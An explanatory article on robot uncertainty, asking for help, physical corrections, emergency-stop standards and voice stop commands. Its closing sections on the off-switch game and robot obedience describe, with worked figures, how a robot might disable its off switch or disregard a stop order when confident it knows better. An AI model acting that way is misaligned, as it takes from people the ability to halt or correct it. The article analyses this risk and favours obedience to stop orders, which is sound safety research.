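Suppose the model writes four actions and gives the fifth option a score of zero. Putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scores 0.45, putting the metal bowl in scores 0.40, and the other two actions score 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.30, the first two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the top score might have been 0.85. The other actions would then share 0.15, so none could reach the threshold, and the robot would act without asking.

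The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Engineers first collect N past examples and label the correct action in each. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores that the model gave to the correct actions from highest to lowest, and use the score at position

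⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, this is the 341st score. If that score is 0.30, the correct action scored at least 0.30 in 341 of the 400 examples.

If a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct action is equally likely to hold any rank among the 401 scores. The correct action therefore has a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of ranking in the top 341 and being kept. This figure is an average over all the sets of 400 examples that the engineers might have collected. Ren and colleagues therefore set a slightly stricter threshold, which gives them 99% confidence that the target holds for the set they have.

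The argument holds even if the language model is poor. A poor model often gives the correct action a low score, which lowers the threshold, so more actions pass it and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for, KnowNo still met its target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

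### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with only partial information about them. Another robot fetched and threw away items in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds up the actions' scores, starting with the highest, and keeps actions until the total passes a set level. They adjusted the simpler rule so that both methods chose the right plan equally often.

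| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting toy food | Adding up scores | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Sorting toy food | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Office kitchen | Adding up scores | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Office kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

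Asking helped a great deal, but the robot needed a person nearby most of the time, partly because the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous. In simulated tests with a target of 85%, the robot asked in 18% of cases when the instruction used an unusual word, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked in 69% when the person said "next to" without giving a side, and in 79% when the person asked for "a few" blocks.

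The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out, that the list of objects is complete, and that the person answers correctly.

### A plea that resembles none of the examples

The ranking argument fails when a new input comes from a different source than the examples. Suppose the 400 examples are all calm requests to move food and drinks, and a person whose sleeve is caught in the gripper screams something that the speech recogniser renders as "no the off off". The language model will still write four possible actions, and nothing in the mathematics determines how it will score the options. It may give each of the five options 0.20. None would then reach 0.30, and KnowNo would ask for help because it acts only when exactly one action remains.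 But the model may also give 0.85 to switching off the stove, and the robot would then do that.

*SentryVLA* (2026) applies conformal prediction to vision-language-action models, but claims the guarantee only for inputs like the calibration examples. On physical robots, it treats the score as a rough warning signal. A separate monitor measures how far the robot's internal state has moved from normal operation and can trigger an intervention. This kind of monitor suits a scream better than a list of actions does, because it doesn't have to interpret the scream. However, its alarm threshold comes from test data and carries no guarantee.

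A guarantee can sometimes hold even when a robot's missions come from a different source than those used for calibration. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to leave fewer actions above the threshold. In one test, researchers calibrated the planner on one set of missions and tried it on another. It still met its 95% target, and it asked for help 48.67% less often than the method they compared it with. But both sets consisted of orderly missions, such as carrying a fire hydrant to a red car in a miniature town, and these differ much less from each other than from a half-heard plea.

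Adding a few pleas to the examples would not be enough, because the guarantee holds only on average across all inputs. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024), a study of robot motion planning, warns that such a guarantee can fail badly for kinds of input that are rare in the examples. If pleas are rare, a robot could get every one of them wrong and still meet its target. Engineers could calibrate a separate threshold on pleas alone. Labelling is quick (Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half for 400 single-step examples), but recordings of people who are really in trouble are much harder to get.

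Like an ordinary rejection threshold, KnowNo's threshold does not depend on how bad each mistake would be. If the robot hears a muffled sound and gives a score of 0.85 to "pass the cup" and 0.10 to "stop moving", it discards "stop moving" and passes the cup. A designer could fix this by having the robot check for a possible stop request before it applies the threshold.

KnowNo also has no way to receive an objection while the arm is moving. The person gives an instruction at the start and speaks again only when the robot asks something, so responding to even a clear "stop" would require separate software.

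### When none of the options fits

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, criticise KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their system starts from movements instead of plans. The robot's control model proposes several movements, a second model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. The vision-language model then chooses the description that best matches the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction again decides which options survive:

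- If one movement survives, the robot carries it out.
- If several options survive, the robot asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" survives, the robot asks a person to step in and correct its movements, and it learns from the correction.

In ambiguous situations, the system did 30% better than earlier methods that took the vision-language model's confidence at face value. Yuan and colleagues intend "none of the above" for tasks that the robot lacks the skill to do. It would also suit a plea that the robot cannot interpret, because it brings in a human to decide what the robot does next. But this would work only if the vision-language model rejected every movement on offer, and Yuan and colleagues note that such models often accept plausible but wrong ones.

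*The Yes-Man Syndrome* measures how often planners decline instructions that they should not carry out. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of 6,069 such instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model Google built for robots, declined 16.5%. Warnings and worked examples in the prompt raised the robotics model's rate to as much as 93.6%. These models write plans, which may explain why they respond to written warnings, while the movement models that Jang and colleagues tested did not. A planner that refused every instruction would score 100% on this measure, so the rate needs to be read alongside the planner's success on legitimate requests.

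### A push that no known goal explains

People also correct robots by hand. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a robot arm with seven joints that carries a cup while a person pushes it towards a better path. The robot describes its goal with a few features of the path, such as the cup's height above the table, and gives each feature a penalty. If someone pushes the arm down, it raises the penalty on height and keeps the cup lower from then on. The usual update is

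new penalties = old penalties − α × ΔΦ,

where ΔΦ is the change that the push made to the features and α sets how fast the robot learns.

This goes wrong when the person cares about something not among the features. In the paper's opening example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people. Her push also brings the cup nearer the table, so the robot concludes that she wants the cup lower.

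Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot measured. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. If the person pushed mostly sideways, and a much smaller push would have lowered the cup just as far, the height was probably not the point. The robot estimates its confidence as

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

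Here u is the push, measured as turning forces on the joints, and ‖u‖² is its squared size. u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The number of forces is k, which is seven for this arm. A 2020 version of the formula also includes a constant that rescales β.

Suppose a push has a squared size of 10 (the figures here are invented). If the most efficient push with the same effect has a squared size of 9, β is 7/2 = 3.5 and the robot has a good explanation. If the most efficient push has a squared size of only 2, β falls to 7/16, or about 0.44.

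To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. They could then compare the values of β for features that the robot knew with those for features it did not know. From this comparison the robot calculates a weight w between 0 and 1, which is higher when the push is more likely to have an explanation among its features. The update becomes

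new penalties = old penalties − α × w × ΔΦ.

When w is 1, the robot learns as before. When w is 0, it learns nothing from the push.

### What the people who pushed the robot noticed

In the main user study, 12 participants corrected the arm on four household tasks. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant tried both the ordinary update and the weighted one without knowing how either worked.

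When the robot lacked the feature, the weighted update brought its path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did not hinder ordinary learning. Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections.

Participants did not report that the robot understood them better or was more likely to do the task as they wanted. This makes sense, because the weighted update only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing. If someone pushes to straighten a tilted cup and the robot has no feature for tilt, the cup stays tilted, but the robot no longer changes its height by mistake. The evidence comes from a small group aged 18 to 30, ten of whom had technical backgrounds, and none of the tasks put anybody at risk.

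### When to discount a push, and when not to

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues consider what a robot should do when its confidence is low for every goal it knows. They suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification if it is handling an object together with a person. If the robot is doing a task near a person who occasionally corrects it, they suggest that it may be appropriate for the robot to ignore the correction and carry on.

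A robot arm should dismiss a push if the push was an accident or if learning the wrong lesson from it would do more harm than learning nothing. Someone who brushes against the arm while reaching for a plate does not want to change how it carries cups. A wrong update would affect the rest of the task, but a person whose correction was dismissed can push again. The arm is also compliant, so it gives way while someone is pushing it.

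The arm can be dangerous if it returns to its planned path after a push. In the paper's opening example, the woman was pushing the arm away from her body, as someone would if it were hurting them. The robot discounts her push because it has no feature for distance to people. The weighted update stops it from moving closer to the table by mistake, but the arm may still return to the position she was pushing it away from.

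Pushing harder may make this worse. If the features change in proportion to the push, doubling its force at the same angle quadruples the difference in the formula and cuts β to a quarter. For the poorly explained push above, β would fall from 0.44 to 0.11. A panicked shove would count for less than a gentle nudge in the same direction. The studies did not test frightened people, but according to the 2020 paper, the method cannot distinguish an unknown goal from a wrong assumption about how people push. Further pushes also have no effect on learning for a short time, because the robot finishes calculating its response to one push before it processes another.

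The robot can also become confident in a wrong explanation. For the 2020 paper, 12 people guided the arm by hand to show it how to keep a cup away from their bodies. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every goal it knew. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which was among the features the robot could take into account, and it became confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A check for low confidence will not detect this kind of misunderstanding. Bobu and colleagues warn that it becomes more likely as a robot's range of possible goals grows, since some goal will then fit almost any single input. A robot that plans with a language model has a very large range of possible goals.

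Much of the conflict disappears if designers have the robot decide separately whether to learn from a push and whether to carry on with its task. Low confidence is a good reason not to change the robot's long-term goals, but it is no evidence that the person is fine. In the first section's example, stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the person is in trouble is above 1%. If one unexplained push in 50 comes from somebody in trouble, the robot should therefore stop after every such push, ask what is wrong and leave its penalties unchanged. In a crowded workshop where people bump into the arm all day, that share could be well below 1%. A robot that carries on there would need some other way for a person to stop it.

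### When a question is worth its cost

A robot that stops after a failure has to decide whether to act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) calculate which is better from the robot's accuracy and a penalty for each outcome. With one retry as the unit, the penalty is 1 for the right repair, 11 for a wrong repair followed by the right one, and 3 for a question. They assume that a person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis.

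Let p be the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right. The average cost of acting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p,

and the average cost of asking is

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Acting and asking have the same expected penalty when p, the robot's chance of being right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for a question is 1, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. Unlike KnowNo's threshold, this one changes with the penalty for being wrong.

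Pathak and Krishna simulated robot failures, choosing the cause of each, and tested whether six open vision-language models could identify it. A robot arm might drop an object because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. It might fail to find an object because something hid it or the light was dim. The models, all much smaller than today's leading ones, saw pictures of each failure and chose a cause from a list.

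None of the models' confidence scores showed when the model was likely to be wrong. One model gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object. Another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. The order of the options often affected the answers more than the evidence did. In three of the six cases that Pathak and Krishna examined, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning reduced how often it was chosen from 78–100% to at most 6%. A designer who tested only with that option last would have thought these models were cautious.

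The models also did not adjust for the penalty for asking a question. Three of the six asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10, and one asked in only 19–29% of cases even when the penalty was low. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend that engineers stage failures before a robot enters service, measure how often it diagnoses them correctly, and use that figure to program when it asks. This has the same weakness as KnowNo's calibration, since the measured accuracy applies only to failures like the staged ones.

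Sometimes the robot can work out what happened without asking anyone. The best image classifier identified why an object had slipped only 55% of the time, while a classifier that used force readings from the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. When the six models received those readings as ten lines of text, four did better than they would have by always naming the most common cause. None had managed this from pictures of dropped objects. A robot arm that someone is pushing has similar readings, which could help it tell a collision from a slip.

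### Answers that the robot misreads

Asking worked well when the answer named the cause in nearly the same words as the robot's list. Pathak and Krishna used a script, in place of a person, to give such answers. The four models they could compare chose the right cause in 70–81% of the cases in which they asked, up from 40% or less on their own.

Pathak and Krishna then gave the same information in more natural ways. An indirect answer implied the cause through an observation, and a narrative answer described what a bystander might have seen.

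| Model | Answer in the list's words | Indirect answer | Narrative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 77.1% | 48.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 75.3% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 70.7% | 68.0% | 62.7% |

The errors came from matching words instead of meaning. When the person said that only half of the object was visible, one model inferred that the robot did not know the object's name. When the person said that the object "skidded out", another inferred that there had been no object. In both cases the robot had asked the right person and received a true answer, but it acted on a misunderstanding of that answer.

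Asking a question can be no better than guessing if the robot misreads the reply. When forced to guess, Qwen2.5-VL was right in about 24% of cases across the two kinds of failure, so acting on its guess would bring an average penalty of 8.6. Under the same scoring, the average penalty for asking would be about 6.1 if the person answered in the list's words. If the person answered indirectly, it would be 8.6, the same as for guessing, and the person would have stopped work to reply. Llama 3.2 would still gain from an indirect answer, so the value of a question depends heavily on which model interprets the reply.

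A frightened person is unlikely to answer in the robot's vocabulary. If the robot asks "Is the object too heavy?", somebody with a trapped finger may say "my hand!", which matches nothing on its list. The two models that Pathak and Krishna examined in most detail made such mismatches more likely, because they never asked "What went wrong?" and mostly asked the person to confirm a cause the model already favoured. An open question would let the person mention the hand, but the robot would then have to interpret a freer answer, and these models did worst at that. Pathak and Krishna tested only single scripted replies, whereas real people also hedge, correct themselves and answer a different question from the one asked.

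### Questions that people can answer

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, try to get better answers by choosing easier questions. They point out that most systems ask whichever question should narrow the options fastest. If that question is hard to answer, people give wrong or uncertain replies and the robot has to ask again. Their system also factors in how easy each question is to answer, and it keeps asking until one object remains.

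An example with invented figures shows the trade-off. Suppose a robot has to identify which of four cups a person wants. Asking whether it is one of the two narrower cups splits them evenly and would provide 1 bit of information if the person always answered correctly. If people answer wrongly 20% of the time, it provides only 0.28 bits. Asking whether the person wants the only red cup splits the cups less evenly but is easier to answer. If everyone can see which cup is red, this question provides 0.81 bits, almost three times as much.

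Other systems spread the clarification over several turns. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) combines dialogue with a model that produces robot movements, so the robot can resolve an ambiguous instruction by talking with the person before it acts. *CLARA* (2026) handles broad requests such as "clean this room" by asking targeted questions until it has a specific description of the result the person wants. Both suit a person who has time to talk and wants the robot to do something.

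A moving robot may not have time to ask a question when somebody wants it to stop. Pathak and Krishna note that a robot holding an unstable object may need to reach a safe point before it speaks. A robot gripping a pan of hot oil would have to put the pan down first, and a bystander who is already too close cannot wait for the question.

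## Stop controls that work without understanding

A bystander who is too close to a robot needs it to stop before its software has identified the reason. Factories have long used a partial solution, the emergency stop, which is usually a red button that halts a machine whatever its software is doing. The button only has to be pressed, so it works equally well for a person whose speech no software can recognise.

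### What an emergency stop has to do

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, published by the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets these requirements, among others:

- A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop.
- The stop must be available at all times and override all other functions, without impairing protective ones such as the release of a trapped person.
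- The machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets the control, and the reset must not restart it.
- The stop must not create new hazards or require any further action.
- Nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button.

The override matters because the software itself may have gone wrong. If the button only sent a request to the program that moves the robot, a frozen program could prevent the stop. ISO (1996) already included this rule. Waymo's "Pull over" button, by contrast, relies on the driving software to carry out the request.

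The last requirement saves time. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should not have to wonder whether stopping will make things worse, so designers have to work this out in advance. In the decision rule from the first section, a deliberate press brings p, the probability that somebody wants a stop, close to 1. If the designers have also kept the danger of stopping, S, low, the machine should stop at every press.

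ISO treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other safeguards, because it works only if someone notices the danger and reacts in time. Standards for particular kinds of machine take precedence over ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops. For industrial robots, that standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025.

### Cutting the power or braking first

The simplest emergency stop, called a category 0 stop, immediately cuts power to the motors. In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its power to brake and loses it only after coming to rest. A category 1 stop can be gentler and sometimes quicker, but it depends on more working parts and fails if the braking control system has failed.

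Cutting the power immediately usually works well for a robot arm with brakes that lock when the power goes off. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so it would fall. If the staff at the Haidilao restaurant had cut the power to their dancing robot, it might have landed on them or on the diners. A safer design might freeze the arms immediately and lower the body to the floor before switching off, but the balance software would have to keep working for another second or two.

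A vehicle at speed keeps rolling when its motor loses power, and it may need that power to steer and brake. Its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2a),

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes hard at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres, and one that brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs about 193. The hard stop is better if a child is in the road, and the gentle one is better if a lorry is close behind. A passenger can press a button without weighing this up only if the car's software does so instead. The car doesn't need to understand the passenger, but it still needs to understand the road.

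### When somebody else holds the button

Some people can't reach a stop button, or can't press it in time. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers performed alongside robot arms while other people held the stop buttons. One dancer had removed their prostheses and was leaning back on cushions while the team tested a robot's movement. The dancer drew in their arms and glanced at the woman holding the button. The robot arm then changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. About two seconds later, as it neared the dancer's thigh, the woman pressed the button and the robot froze.

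The button operator could interpret the scene, so the robot did not have to. But she watched one robot the whole time, whereas each of Waymo's remote assistants covers dozens of cars. A second robot opposite kept moving when she pressed her button, because it had its own button and operator. This let the other dancer continue undisturbed, but in a room with several robots, someone in a hurry could press the wrong button.

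### European rules from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, which was the start date before a correction listed by IBF Solutions. A 2026 law on AI left the start date unchanged, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under the 2026 law, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

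The regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see, identify and reach quickly. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and losing power or the network connection must not prevent a stop that somebody has already ordered.

It also covers remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines, such as robots that carry goods around a warehouse. Where such supervision is relevant, it must meet several conditions:

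- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state.
- The supervisor can do this only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are working.
- The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention.
- The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

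This gives the supervisor a power that the Waymo agent did not have when speaking to Mike Johns in his circling car. But the supervisor does not have to watch continuously, and so may need an alert to know when to use it. A machine that doesn't recognise a scream as a sign of danger may not send that alert.

The regulation also exempts the travelling function of mobile machines from its section on stop controls, so it doesn't guarantee pedestrians a red button that stops a delivery robot's wheels. Separate rules cover braking, and an autonomous machine must stay in a protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk requires it. The regulation does not apply to cars that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules or to machines specially designed for the police.

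One European Union provision does call for a kind of understanding. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines with self-evolving behaviour to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures or facial expressions. This requirement appears under ergonomics, separately from the stop controls, so a manufacturer cannot offer these responses in place of an emergency stop.

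### Shouting "stop"

*An Experimental Safety Response Mechanism for an Autonomous Moving Robot* describes a factory controller that also stops the system when a worker says "emergency", in case nobody is near a button. The design assumes that the microphone can pick up a distant voice and suppress noise, which are two of the hardest parts of stopping a machine by voice. It also uses Google's online speech recogniser, so it would probably fail without an internet connection.

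Small tests of spoken stop commands have gone well. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a robot recognised "stop robot" 10 times out of 10 both in quiet conditions and in noise like that of a busy restaurant. It recognised "open tool" and "close tool" only 7 times out of 10 in the noise. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports that a robot arm detected "STOP" in every trial with three participants.

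Such tests are too small to show that a stop command is safe. A robot that misses 26% of commands still has about a 5% chance, (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, of catching ten in a row, so ten successes cannot rule out a robot that misses one command in four. To show with 95% confidence that a robot misses fewer than 1%, engineers would need about 300 trials without a failure. They would also need many speakers, because *WeHelp* (2024) found that speech recognition on a wheelchair user's helper robot depended heavily on accent. The restaurant test had only one speaker.

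Some designs make a missed request more likely by requiring more than one word. *Marvin* (2021) tested a home assistance robot that listens for a trigger word before it accepts a command. With people talking nearby, it detected the trigger word 95% of the time and then understood 84% of the commands, which implies that about one command in five failed. *Quadrupedal Robotic Guide Dog with Vocal Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) counts it as a success when a simulated robot ignored "Take me to the office" because the user had not first said "Hey A1". Requiring that phrase is sensible for a destination, but a blind person about to walk into a hole will probably not say it before asking the robot to stop.

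A high rejection threshold can have the same effect. The robot arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) obeys the Korean word for "stop" only when the confidence score is above 0.9. If that score is a true probability, this threshold implies that a needless stop is nine times as bad as a missed request. It is hard to see why that would be so for an arm that assembles a wooden puzzle.

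Industrial noise makes speech recognition less accurate. In *The Effect of Different Occupational Background Noises on Voice Recognition Accuracy*, Li, Yerebakan and colleagues mixed recordings of short words, including "stop", with the sounds of chainsaws, hammering, pile driving and other work. Both speech recognisers they tested became significantly less accurate above 60 decibels. The loudest mixtures were around 70–80 decibels, while a real chainsaw reaches about 108. Some command words were also easy to confuse with one another, which can cause false triggers as well as missed requests.

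Published counts of false triggers are hard to find. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) rates the risk from an unrecognised stop request as high and the risk from an unintended stop as low for a robot that helps with breast scans. To reduce unintended stops, it recommends filtering out low-confidence speech and guarding the stop button against accidental presses. Both measures could cause the robot to miss more stop requests, so the paper also recommends several ways to stop it, at least one of them built to safety standards and independent of the user interface.

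A recogniser could also use what the robot is doing to interpret speech. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), a workshop report, points out that people become more likely to say "stop", "wait" or "no" once a robot starts to move. Suppose an unclear sound is five times as likely if the person said "stop" as if they said something else. If 1% of utterances are "stop", the chance that the person said "stop" is about 5%. If 10% of utterances are "stop" when the robot is moving, the chance rises to 36%. The same sound could then justify stopping a moving robot but not interrupting one at rest.

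Robots take time to respond even to commands they recognise. The wheelchair in *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* took an average of 0.8 seconds to respond to spoken commands. In that time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel another 80 centimetres. Ending the stop by voice is also risky, because the arm that stopped at "STOP" could move again if the recogniser mistook silence for "OKAY".

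### The off-switch game

An emergency stop works only if the machine does not disable it. A capable machine could have a reason to do so, since it cannot finish its task once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would do better by its own standards if it left the switch working.

In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot plans to clear a table. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it would destroy something important, at a loss of 20. Its three choices then have these expected values:

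- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if the person stops the robot exactly when the plan is bad.

The robot gains 6 by leaving the decision to the person, because the person knows something the robot does not. If the robot were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

The argument weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

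7 × (1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e,

which is more than 1 as long as e is below about 46%. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it puts the chance of a good plan at 95%, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it should wait only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

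*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. The original game is also limited to one decision, in which the robot can learn only from the person's choice. A robot that could learn about the person's wishes in some other way might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### Should a robot obey a mistaken order?

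*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from all past orders. If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of the person is correct, the second robot does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

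The confident robot in the example above shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time and tells it to stop. The robot calculates that the chance of a good plan has dropped from 95% to 68%. Carrying on still has an expected value of about 0.4, so it disregards the order. But if the robot was overconfident and the chance was really 70% before the order, it is only 21% afterward. Carrying on then has an expected value of about −13.8, a much larger loss than the 0.4 the robot expected to gain by disobeying.

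Milli and colleagues found a similar danger in simulations. A robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. The robot arm that Bobu and colleagues tested had the more dangerous fault, because its model left out distance to people.

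One remedy is for the robot to obey a person's first ten orders while checking how well its model explains them. If the model would often have led it to disobey a first order, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models lacked features and did not hold back those with complete models. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should for now err on the side of obedience. The case for obeying is strongest for stop orders in places where stopping is safe, because obeying a mistaken one usually only wastes time.

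### When the order does not get through

Both arguments assume that the order reaches the robot. In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot observes every order before deciding whether to obey. Even a perfectly obedient robot will carry on if it never registers a shout.

In the table-clearing example, suppose the person makes no mistakes, but the robot treats silence as permission and misses a share m of stop orders. Waiting is then worth 7 − 6m. If the robot misses every order, waiting is worth 1, the same as acting without asking. The robot may also become overconfident. If it misses 20% of stop orders but assumes it hears them all, silence makes it certain that the plan is good, when the chance is only 92%.

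The robot could instead wait for a clear go-ahead. If it misses 20% of those, waiting is worth 7 × 0.8 = 5.6, slightly less than the 5.8 it gets by treating silence as permission. But if a bad plan would do 100 units of harm instead of 20, treating silence as permission is worth only 1, while waiting is still worth 5.6. The robot should therefore treat silence as a signal to stop when a mistake would be very harmful.

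Engineers already build machines that stop without detecting what has happened to the operator. Under the Machinery Regulation, a self-propelled machine that the driver controls on foot may move only while the driver keeps operating the control, so it stops if the driver faints or runs away. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time. Some people grip harder when they panic, so some robot controllers have a switch that stops the robot if the operator either lets go or squeezes hard.

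This works for a person already operating the machine. A pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot has no control to let go of, and a robotaxi passenger who had to hold a switch for the whole trip could not safely fall asleep. A physical stop control can work for them even if the software never registers their order, provided they can reach it and it is safe to stop there.
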